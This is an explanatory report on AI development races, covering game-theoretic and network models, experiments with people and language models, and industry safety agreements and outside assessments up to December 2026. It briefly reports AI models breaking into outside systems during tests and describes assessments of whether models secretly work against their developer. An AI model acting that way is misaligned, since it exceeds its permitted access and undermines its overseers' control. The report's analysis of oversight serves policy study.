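Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI fails, every team suffers a disaster.

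Suppose capability ranges from 0 to 2, so dropping all precautions is worth half of that range. Suppose also that each team would find a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The model's formulas then give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

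In this model, adding teams makes the race more dangerous. When no team knows its own capability or its rivals', cutting corners improves a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. But cutting corners adds to the risk of disaster only if that team wins, which is less likely with more rivals, so each team has less reason to be careful.

Knowledge of the teams' capabilities also raises the chance of disaster, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to take risks. Adding teams generally raises the chance too, but it can lower it when teams know only their own capability and capability matters far more than risk-taking. If capability ranges from 0 to 8, the chance of disaster is 2.1 per cent with two teams and 1.6 per cent with five. This is because only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely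 to win against four rivals than against one.

If every team knows every other team's capability, the most capable team always wins, and its safety level equals its lead over the second-best team, up to a maximum of 1. A leader that is 0.3 ahead has only a 30 per cent chance of avoiding disaster, while one that is a full unit ahead is completely safe. The outcome therefore depends only on the top two teams, and the second-best team has a large influence on safety even though it never wins.

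Less hostility between teams also makes the leader more careful. If the teams disliked a rival's success half as much, a leader 0.3 ahead would double its safety level to 0.6. But a careful team that loses the race does nothing for safety in this model, because other teams don't copy its precautions and only the winner's AI affects the outcome.

### Safe and unsafe play

In a race game that The Anh Han and three colleagues published in 2020, players copy one another, so caution can spread. Cimpeanu and colleagues used this game to study how the result depends on who competes with whom. The earlier two-developer example was a simplified version that counted only the final prize. In the full game, two developers also share a market in every round, and safe developers pay for their precautions. If customers find out that a developer is unsafe, they reject its product for that round.

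Cimpeanu and colleagues distinguish an early race, in which the prize is close, from a late race, in which the prize is so far away that everyday income matters more. In their early race, a prize of 10,000 is 100 rounds away, or 100 per round, as in the earlier example. The speed advantage of one and a half times and the one-half risk of disaster are also the same. The market is worth 4 per round, precautions cost 1, and customers detect an unsafe developer half the time.

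When two safe developers compete, each gets 50 from the prize and 2 from the market and spends 1 on precautions, which leaves 51. An unsafe developer facing a safe one gets 150 from the prize and an average of 1.2 from the market, but the risk of disaster halves that total to 75.6. Its safe rival gets nothing from the prize and 2.8 from the market, or 1.8 after precautions.

Two unsafe developers each get 75 from the prize and 1.5 from the market, and the risk of disaster halves this to 38.25. The market figure is (1 − *p*²)*b*/2, where *p* is the chance that customers find a developer out and *b* is the value of the market. (The printed payoff matrix leaves out the square, but the derivation in the text includes it.)

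In the late race, the prize is a million rounds away, so it adds almost nothing to the payoff from each round. The next table compares the early race with two late races in which customers identify unsafe developers 60 per cent of the time.

| Average payoff per round | Early race, 50% risk of disaster | Late race, 30% risk | Late race, 10% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, against a safe rival | 51 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
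| Unsafe, against a safe rival | 75.6 | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| Safe, against an unsafe rival | 1.8 | 2.04 | 2.04 |
| Unsafe, against an unsafe rival | 38.25 | 0.90 | 1.16 |

As in the simplified version, when the risk of disaster is between about 33 and 78 per cent, safe development in the early race would be better for both developers, but unsafe development prevails.

In the late race, a developer does better by playing safe, whether its rival is safe or unsafe. If the risk of disaster is 30 per cent, safe play by both is also best for the group. But at 10 per cent, two unsafe developers would each get a payoff of 1.16 and two safe ones only 1.01, so the developers end up more cautious than is good for them. Cimpeanu and colleagues treat unsafe play at that level of risk as desirable innovation, though outsiders who would suffer in a disaster might disagree.

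### Copying on a network

Cimpeanu and colleagues simulated populations in which each developer is always safe or always unsafe until it copies someone else. Every developer plays the game with each of its neighbours and adds up its payoffs. Then a randomly chosen developer compares its total with that of a random neighbour, and copies the neighbour's behaviour with probability

1 / (1 + e^(own total − neighbour's total)).

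A developer has a 73 per cent chance of copying a neighbour whose total is higher by 1, and a chance of over 99 per cent if it is higher by 5. Totals in the early race differ by tens or hundreds, so developers almost always copy a neighbour with a higher total and almost never copy one with a lower total.

They compared four main kinds of network:

| Network | Developers | Who competes with whom | Unsafe play in the early race |
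|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 100 | Everyone with everyone | Common wherever theory predicts it |
| Square grid | 1,024 | Each with its four neighbours | Almost the same |
| Scale-free | 1,000 | Four rivals on average, but a few have far more | Much less common |
| Scale-free with clusters | 1,000 | The same, but a developer's rivals often compete with each other too | Least common |

A scale-free network grows one member at a time. Newcomers mostly link to members that already have many links, so a few members become hubs with far more connections than average. The grid is also highly structured but had almost no effect on safety, so the effect seems to come from members having unequal numbers of rivals.

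In the early race, hubs, the developers with the most connections, settled on safe play more often than other developers did, especially when the risk of disaster was high. When the risk was near the bottom of the range in which unsafe play prevails, the uneven network did little to make play safer. In the late race, hubs tended towards unsafe play, whether or not unsafe play was better for the group.

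### Committed safe developers

Cimpeanu and colleagues then made some developers stay safe whatever they earned, starting with the best connected (the hubs). In the early race with a 50 per cent risk of disaster, unsafe play fell sharply as they converted the hubs. Converting developers with a medium number of links helped less, and the benefit soon levelled off. When they converted the same developers in reverse order, the sharp initial fall disappeared, so most of the reduction came from converting the hubs.

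In the early race, converting only a tenth of the hubs, chosen at random, did not remove the problem. It remained even when the researchers sped those hubs up or gave them so much money that every neighbour would want to copy them.

In the late race, one developer committed to safety, 0.1 per cent of the population, was usually enough to make all the others develop safely if it was the largest hub in the network. This is weaker evidence that one company can change an industry than it appears. At a 30 per cent risk, developing safely has a higher payoff against every rival, and a fully connected population would become safe without a committed developer, so the committed developer mainly corrects a problem that the uneven network created.

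At a 10 per cent risk, the same developer does harm by the model's standard, because it brings everyone to safe play when they would all earn about 15 per cent more by being unsafe. Converting hubs to safe play in a low-risk early race did less harm, since most of the other developers carried on innovating. A regulator would therefore need to know both how close the prize is and how high the risk is before deciding whether to push the largest developers towards caution.

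### Why hubs matter, and when they don't

A hub's influence comes from its large total income. In the early race, a safe hub might have 30 rivals, one of which is an unsafe developer with four rivals. That developer can earn at most 75.6 from each rival, or about 302 in total. The hub earns 51 from each safe rival and 1.8 from each unsafe one, so it out-earns the developer once six of its rivals are safe. Its rivals then start to copy it, which raises its income further. An unsafe hub earns 75.6 from each safe rival but only 38.25 from each unsafe one, so its income falls as its rivals copy it.

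The advantage nearly vanishes if each developer's total payoff is divided by its number of links. The safe hub's average is then at most 51, while an unsafe developer averages 57 if two of its four rivals are safe. Cimpeanu and colleagues reran their simulations with payoffs divided this way, and the uneven networks behaved much like the even ones.

Which version is more realistic depends on what the developers are competing for. In the original version, every link is a separate race with its own prize, so a developer with 30 rivals competes for 30 prizes. That could describe a large company that sells in many markets, but not several labs racing to build the same system, because they all compete for a single prize.

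Cimpeanu and colleagues also modelled a fully connected population in which 10 per cent of developers always developed safely. They found that these developers had very little effect on the rest, and suggested that copying would have to be much more random for them to matter.

The next table shows why, using the payoffs when five labs all race one another under the early-race rules and some of them commit to safety.

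| Committed labs | Each committed lab earns | Each unsafe lab earns |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 153 |
| One | 7 | 190 |
| Two | 56 | 228 |
| Three | 106 | 265 |
| Four | 155 | 302 |

An unsafe lab always earns more than one committed to safety, so unsafe labs have no reason to copy committed ones. Each new commitment also increases what the remaining unsafe labs earn, because a safe lab is easier to beat. If all five labs were safe, each would earn 204, but they will not reach that outcome by copying whichever lab earns the most.

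The leading AI developers probably resemble these five labs more than they resemble a scale-free network, because there are few of them and they sell general-purpose models to many of the same customers. The network result may be a better guide to the wider industry, where hundreds of smaller companies each compete with a giant in one market but rarely with one another. If so, a leading developer could have a lot of influence over small firms but very little over its closest rivals.

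### When one lab slows down

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, modeled a small group of labs that each choose how fast to go. In his main example, three labs race from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its computing power among customers, safety and research on capabilities. Going faster improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize but adds to a risk of catastrophe that all three share.

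If the labs race, each puts half of its computing power into capabilities research. They finish in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe along the way. A common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff would extend this to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to 6 per cent. The 75 per cent figure comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and isn't an estimate of the real danger. The rule is extreme, since it leaves only 0.06 per cent of computing power for capabilities research. If the rule could delay the labs by at most a year, the chance of catastrophe would be 47 per cent.

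If only one lab followed the strict rule, the risk would fall much less. Each lab produces a third of the risk in this model, so if the other two carried on unchanged, the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75 to 61 per cent. Gan found that the rivals would slow down too, but only partly.

When one lab slows down slightly, whether its rivals slow down or speed up depends on the number of labs and the value of the prize. Each rival becomes likelier to win and so has more to lose from a catastrophe, which is a reason to slow down. But if a rival's chance of winning is still well below a half, extra speed also raises that chance by more than before, which is a reason to speed up. In Gan's model, rivals slow down if the prize is worth more than *N*(*N* − 2) times what each lab keeps whether or not it wins, where *N* is the number of labs, and speed up if it is worth less. With two labs,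 the rival always slows down. With three labs, the prize must be worth more than three times that amount for rivals to slow down, and with five labs, more than 15 times.

Fudenberg and Koh show how two firms can deter each other from racing without a rule. Racing makes their profits grow faster but raises the risk of a disaster that would end those profits. Suppose safety research advances at half the speed of all-out development, and that if both firms developed at full speed, their profits would grow by 10 per cent a year. Slowing to the pace of safety research would reduce that growth by 5 percentage points. If a race would bring a steady risk of disaster of at least 5 per cent a year, both firms can keep to the slower pace, because each knows that the other will race if it does.

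The two firms always race when the risk is low, and racing is no longer stable when the risk is high. At levels in between, either racing or restraint can sustain itself, so the firms' expectations of each other may decide which occurs. This gives a leading firm a kind of influence it lacks in the copying model. If it could convince its rival that it would stop racing when the rival did, both might switch to restraint.

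Fudenberg and Koh also found that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can temporarily hide their latest capabilities, because a firm that breaks the truce can build a lead before its rival notices. Armstrong and colleagues had found that knowing rivals' capabilities makes a race more dangerous. The results differ because Armstrong's teams choose their level of safety once and cannot respond afterwards, so they can use what they know about rivals only to decide how much safety to give up. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond at any time, so when they can see each other's capabilities, each can make its restraint depend on the other's. Real developers watch one another constantly, which makes the newer result more relevant to a long race, though the older one may still apply to a final sprint that ends before anyone can react.

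Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people across most kinds of work.) In their model, when the same resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and disaster becomes more likely if AGI arrives. Above a critical number of firms, they all keep racing even though each expects to be worse off if AGI is built. An industry just above that number could be sensitive to what a single firm does, since one merger might bring it back below. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a cautious public developer can sometimes improve matters. This public developer is the closest that any of these newer models comes to a committed safe developer.

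These models all simplify the list of players. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) has only two, which fits a race between the United States and China, but it acknowledges that the real race may also include private companies and smaller states. It also assumes that both players learn about safety equally fast, so neither can be the more careful researcher. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, criticizes existing models for concentrating on winner-takes-all races and ignoring users and regulators. Users and regulators could both reward a careful developer in ways the models' payoffs leave out.

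### People and language models in the race

The network result assumes that developers copy success, but people in an experimental version of the race responded more to what their rival had just done. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired participants online and analysed the choices of 338 of them. In each round, a player who chose unsafe play moved one and a half steps instead of one and earned more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, and whoever was ahead at the end won a prize. Each unsafe choice raised the winner's risk of losing everything, up to 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

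Before the experiment, the researchers predicted that people would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, and that people's general attitudes to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. In later exploratory analyses, the clearest pattern was that people tended to play unsafe after their rival did. Among players who were level in the race and had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played unsafe.

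The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The main estimate was only just statistically significant when the analysis accounted for each person's first move, and not significant otherwise.

If real developers reciprocate in this way, a careful lab could influence a rival directly, without having to earn more than the rival does. But always playing safe is a poor strategy in this game, because a rival that plays unsafe once and safe from then on stays half a step ahead and takes the whole prize. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60 per cent, that rival's chance of losing everything is only about 7 per cent. So a player that punishes unsafe moves might do more for safety than one that always plays safe.

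In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same game, with up to five players. In the first five rounds of the two-player game, the share of unsafe choices ranged from 17 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83 per cent for one of Google's Gemini models, compared with 56 per cent for people. Adding a fourth or fifth player had no consistent effect. These results are weak evidence about companies, and it isn't clear that the models understood the game. A small open-weight model that Pham and colleagues checked in detail recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22 per cent of the time.

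### Role-playing the race

A role-playing game can include things that the formal models leave out, such as spying, elections and war. In Intelligence Rising, players act as governments and technology companies, usually including the United States, China and developers such as Google or Baidu, competing to build AI that would transform the world. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) drew lessons from 43 games, totalling almost 200 hours, held between September 2020 and July 2024.

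The evidence from these games is what the three lead facilitators reported when an outside expert questioned them in a structured way, so it depends on what they remembered and which events they thought important. The game's creators designed it partly to raise awareness of catastrophic risk, and its starting conditions resemble a race among a few powerful players, so it is not surprising that races and concentrated power came up. The games are more informative about what players did once they were in a race.

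In the games, companies often stressed safety to governments while giving it low priority internally. Several teams often reached the most powerful AI at about the same time, so a slight lead didn't decide the outcome the way it does in Armstrong's model. Players usually split into an American and a Chinese bloc, and the losing side often used military force to stop the other from deploying its AI. A company's lead could therefore make the world less safe even if the company was careful.

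Players usually cooperated only when a government stepped in, for example by taking over the companies or partnering with them. Even then they struggled to trust each other, and deception was common. Gruetzemacher and colleagues nevertheless concluded that good outcomes almost always needed coordination between competitors. They also thought that the few actors with both the resources and an understanding of the risks could do an unusual amount of good, by sharing safety research or brokering agreements, or an unusual amount of harm, by racing ahead or publishing dangerous technology.

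Theft was among the most common events in all the games. Players stole the weights of rivals' models or the methods used to build them, so a leader that stopped its own work could not be sure that a rival wouldn't continue it.

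## Which leading actors cooperate on safety, and on what?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have joined most of the safety schemes open to leading AI developers. Almost none of these schemes include the leading Chinese developers. The four companies cooperate mainly by letting others test their models and by publishing their safety policies. None has announced an agreement with a rival to limit how fast it develops AI.

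### Who has joined what

The broadest scheme is the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). In May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish how they would measure and control severe risks from their models. According to the UK government, they also promised, as a last resort, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not reduce its risks enough. Four more companies joined later.

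The EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI models is voluntary. Signing it gives a developer a recognised way to show that it meets its duties under the AI Act, which also apply to companies that don't sign. Signatories agree, for example, to define levels of risk by what a model can do, including at least one level that the model hasn't reached yet. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

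The Frontier Model Forum is an industry non-profit that funds safety research and runs an arrangement for its members to share information. Very little about this arrangement is public. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* lists the Forum's six members in 2025 as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

Direct cooperation between rivals is rarer. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models. Anthropic reasoned that no single team can think of every useful test. VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* reported that models which reason before answering generally resisted attempts to talk them out of their safeguards. But each company tested only models the other had already released, so the exercise could not have caught problems in an unreleased model, like the one behind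 most of the Hugging Face attack.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, graded seven developers on safety in July 2025, partly using the questionnaire answers in its *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025). None scored above a D for its plans to prevent existential risks.

The table combines these schemes. The policy column uses a count from December 2025, and the EU column uses the European Commission's list from August 2025.

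| Developer | Seoul commitments | Published policy | EU code | Frontier Model Forum | Cross-test with a rival | Safety grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | C |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | C− |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Not graded |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | D |
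| xAI | Yes | Yes | In part | No | No | D |
| Mistral | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | Not graded |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | Yes | No | No | No | No | F |
| DeepSeek | No | No | No | No | No | F |
| Alibaba | No | No | No | No | No | Not graded |
| Moonshot | No | No | No | No | No | Not graded |

Western governments or companies run all of these schemes, so the table understates what Chinese developers have promised. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a separate set of safety commitments from a Chinese industry alliance. The grades also depend partly on what companies choose to publish, so a secretive developer may be safer than its grade suggests, though outsiders could not tell.

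### Signing, doing and being checked

The Seoul signatories had until the next summit, in February 2025, to publish their safety policies. By December 2025, 12 of the 20 had done so, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and originally proposed such policies. Mistral and Z.ai were among the eight that had not.

The 12 policies differ a good deal. All of them describe safeguards for releasing a model and some form of oversight. Nine give conditions for halting a release, and eight give conditions for halting development. Amazon and xAI, for example, give conditions for halting a release but not for halting development. Only seven describe how the company will ensure that its tests don't underestimate a model's capabilities. All 12 provide for revisions, so a company can change a condition it dislikes.

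Only three of the policies, those from Google DeepMind, Naver and xAI, named loss of control or misalignment among the dangers they covered. OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies covered cyberattacks but named neither of these dangers. In 2026, models from both companies broke into outside systems during tests.

Developers have also been slow to keep promises on outside testing. At the Bletchley summit in 2023, four agreed to let governments test models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report from April 2024 that three of the four had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute pre-release access.

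Outside testers had better access to models by 2025, at least at OpenAI. The company told the Future of Life Institute that it had given them early versions of its o3 model as well as the final candidate for release. The testers included the American and British government institutes, METR and Apollo Research. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes its work with the government testers as voluntary, so OpenAI could end it at any time.

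In a report, the Frontier Model Forum distinguishes outside assessments that review how a developer ran its own tests from those that apply independent methods. A review can show that the developer drew the wrong conclusion from its tests, but an independent method is more likely to find a danger the developer never thought to test for.

### From the staff letter to Amodei's essay

In July 2026, employees of frontier companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, which asks the US government to support tools for pacing AI development. Of the first 20 signatories listed late that month, eight came from Anthropic, four from Google, four from OpenAI or its foundation, three from Meta and one from Thinking Machines. None worked for xAI, Microsoft or a Chinese developer.

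The 20 included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, so some of the people leading AI development were asking for help to slow it down. But the letter did not commit anyone to slowing down. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, added that he would like the companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

In early August, officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other large companies at the White House to clear up confusion about how the government would regulate frontier models. Smaller developers complained that the government was keeping its rules private (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*).

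On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he warned that AI agents acting on their own might take over the entire internet, possibly within six months. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes how three rivals endorsed the essay within nine hours. Elon Musk, whose SpaceX now owns xAI, wrote that "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, thought the direction was correct but the details needed work. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not endorse the essay that day.

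ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes Amodei's three-part plan. First, each leading developer would admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company with nearly the same access as an employee. They would have offices, badges and company laptops. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from their governments.

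The third part was an agreement with authoritarian governments, above all China's. Amodei thought a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest to agree on. He thought a deal to test models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on self-improving AI harder still. He compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other.

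The first part was the only one a company could carry out alone. Anthropic committed to it without waiting for anyone else, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. David Sacks, a former Trump official, challenged both companies to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, the essay was "just another bid for regulatory capture". Sacks had long opposed such rules, but his challenge was fair, because a company can call for a general slowdown without giving anything up until the slowdown happens.

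### The White House Accord

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It created no new legal duties, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four "layers of controls and audits":

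- Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and makes sure that they don't hack into systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the same things.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal team and the auditor.

Zuckerberg called the Accord "a significant positive step". It was an easier step than Amodei had proposed, since none of the four layers limits the pace of development. The companies will meet to set common standards, but Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord doesn't provide for a common auditor or testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor and decide with them what counts as passing.

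The signatories also did not promise to publish their auditors' findings or to stop work on a model that fails an audit. Nvidia agreed to the same terms as the others, which concern a company's own models. It made no promise about what its customers build with its chips, although that is where it has the most influence.

Only Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI both belong to the Frontier Model Forum and signed the Accord. Microsoft and Amazon belong to the Forum but did not sign the Accord. Nvidia and xAI signed it but were not on the Forum's 2025 list of members.

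### OpenAI's outside assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. California sued the company the same week, and the state's attorney general claimed that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* explains what each assessor will do, and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) describes the limits. Mother Jones may be biased, because its parent organisation has sued OpenAI.

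| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo can interview, and can withhold some information |
| METR | How well OpenAI aligns and monitors models, mainly in its largest run of training by trial and reward | A narrower scope than METR had proposed |
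| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own tests of whether models behave as intended | Access only to models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish findings |

This is less access than Altman promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She argued that talking to staff helps assessors find their blind spots. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve the company before any substantial discussion, which might well deter employees from reporting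 bad news about a manager.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. It also said assessors could ask to speak to other employees. The company linked the programme to the White House Accord, which requires much less than Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, took this as a sign that OpenAI was retreating from the pledge, but considered the four assessors credible and was glad the programme existed.

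The programme is nevertheless a big improvement on what came before. After the Hugging Face attack, three outside researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose work was often wrong or hard to understand. Apollo will have four months. The assessors can also see some unreleased models, source code and training data, none of which OpenAI and Anthropic gave each other in 2025. Their findings will matter most if they can publish them even when OpenAI would prefer they didn't.

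### The December milestones

On 3 December, officials met the Accord's six signatories to set deadlines (CNA, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will introduce its controls. It is to have minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The companies "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the same date.

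These dates are more useful than the general promises of September because outsiders can check whether a company has hired an auditor. But each company sets its own minimum, so outsiders can't tell whether the controls are any good. None of the dates concerns pace. The next table compares progress by early December with the plan in Amodei's essay.

| Part of the plan | Who has to act | Progress by early December 2026 |
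|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | One company at a time | Anthropic and OpenAI made the pledge, and OpenAI began with narrower access |
| Common standards and limits on pace | Leading developers, with government help | Six companies agreed to meet about standards, but not to limit their pace |
| An agreement with China | Governments | The US and China agreed to a dialogue, but not to limits on development |

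### Where cooperation is dense and where it is thin

In the table of schemes, cooperation is concentrated in the United States. Counting xAI's partial signature, the six American developers have 24 of a possible 30 "yes" marks in the first five columns, leaving out the safety grades. The other five developers have three of a possible 25, and two of those three are Mistral's. Every American developer in the table except Microsoft has a further mark for the Accord, and none of the others do. The gap was just as wide in the schemes open to Chinese companies, which could hardly have signed an accord with the US president.

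Developers have accepted limits on paper, although their cooperation is usually described as strong on testing and weak on limits. The Seoul signatories promised not to develop a model with risks they couldn't control, and eight of the published policies include conditions for halting development. But each developer decides for itself where its limit is and whether it has reached it, so no single limit applies to several developers at once. No scheme in the table gives a rival, a regulator or an outside assessor the power to say that a company must stop.

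Testing came first because a developer that tests its models carefully finds some of its own faults, whatever its rivals do, and can advertise the result to customers, whereas a developer that slows down alone could lose its lead. Testing also helps a company argue that it can regulate itself. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may be the industry's only way to avoid a harsher crackdown.

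The gaps matter much more for the misuse of published weights than for accidents with the newest systems. The companies most likely to cause such an accident are also the ones that cooperate most, but DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai all publish weights and have one "yes" in the table between them.

### Competition with China and among the companies

Amodei accepts that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because otherwise Chinese developers would overtake them. Earlier estimates put the leading Chinese models roughly four to eight months behind. If those estimates are right, his condition allows only a fairly short delay, unless China slows down too or export controls widen the gap. ABC News also lists the profits at stake and President Trump's opposition as obstacles. Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition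 law before working on safety.

### The obstacle of competition law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US competition law, bans agreements between companies that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds as illegal "per se", so companies can't defend them by pointing to benefits. Agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output usually fall in this group, and a joint pause in AI development looks a lot like an agreement to restrict output.

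*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* applies these rules to a pausing scheme that Alaga and Schuett proposed in 2023. Under the scheme, a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers pause work on similar models until they have adequate safeguards. The legal risk depends on how the developers arrange the pauses.

| Arrangement | Risk under US competition law |
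|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself whether to pause | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Developers sign a contract to pause if any of their models fails | High, because a court may treat it as illegal per se |
| Each developer signs with the same auditor, and pauses if the auditor reports that anyone's model has failed | Considerable, though an independent auditor and objective tests might persuade a court to weigh the benefits |
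| A law requires developers to pause | None |

OpenAI's Charter includes a safety promise that could conflict with antitrust law. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI promises to stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI can lawfully stop competing on its own. But it would need the rival's consent to assist it, and the two companies might then have an illegal agreement to restrict output. The question may never reach a court, because the Charter doesn't define which projects would qualify.

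Other kinds of cooperation carry smaller risks. If two developers agreed on a minimum price for their safest models to pay for safety research, they would be fixing prices. Testing each other's unreleased models could reveal when a rival plans to launch, and competition authorities worry that companies can use such information to coordinate without a formal agreement.

Still, most safety work is probably lawful. The same paper accepts that courts would probably uphold joint testing and sharing incident reports under the rule of reason, and that regulators have limited resources for investigations. But it argues that legal uncertainty alone can deter companies, since even a case they would win costs money and damages their reputation. A sympathetic administration can't remove that uncertainty, because state attorneys general and private companies can sue too.

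Altman's reply is right about embedded evaluators, since each company can admit them without an agreement with its rivals, but it doesn't settle the question of a joint limit on pace. Competition law is a real obstacle to such a limit, which is the second part of Amodei's plan. It is a poor excuse for failing to carry out the first part, embedding evaluators, because it doesn't stop OpenAI from giving METR wider access or the Accord's signatories from publishing their audits.

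The paper considers several ways to change the law:

- Congress could extend a 1993 law on joint research. That law already guarantees the rule of reason for many joint projects and can limit damages to the actual loss instead of three times as much. It excludes restrictions on output, so Congress would need to add a narrow exception for safety pauses.
- Congress could exempt the exchange of information about frontier AI risks, as it did for cybersecurity threats in 2015. The Law Reform Institute has drafted such an exemption.
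- The competition authorities could replace the guidelines on cooperation between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024, and say which safety projects they would leave alone.
- Developers could ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan in advance.

The last two would be quicker, but they would not protect the companies from private lawsuits. The old guidelines are also a poor model for frontier AI. They presumed that cooperation was lawful if the companies together held no more than 20 per cent of the market, or if at least three independent research efforts could compete with a joint research project. An agreement among the leading AI developers would fail the first test. It might also fail the second if it included every frontier developer, as a joint pause would need to.

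## When one leading developer shows restraint, do the others follow?

Leading AI developers copy one another's less demanding safety practices, such as publishing a written safety policy. There is much less evidence that they slow down because a rival has. OpenAI and Anthropic both held back work in 2026, but each was dealing with its own problems, and Google kept releasing models. A leader that pauses alone can delay a dangerous capability only by the length of its lead.

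### The race to the top

Dario Amodei uses the phrase "race to the top" for his theory of how one careful company can make a whole industry safer. He says that rivals can adopt Anthropic's safety methods once it publishes them, that good practices attract talented people, which pushes rivals to match them, and that detailed public reports on risk help outsiders oversee the industry. He denies that the phrase means rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

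Amodei describes recruitment most fully. Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom joined because of a particular practice at the company. When one of them accepts, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this practice was the reason. Once a few candidates have done so, he says, the other companies almost always become much more interested in it. He compares the effect to Adam Smith's invisible hand and thinks people underestimate it because it works through many separate decisions.

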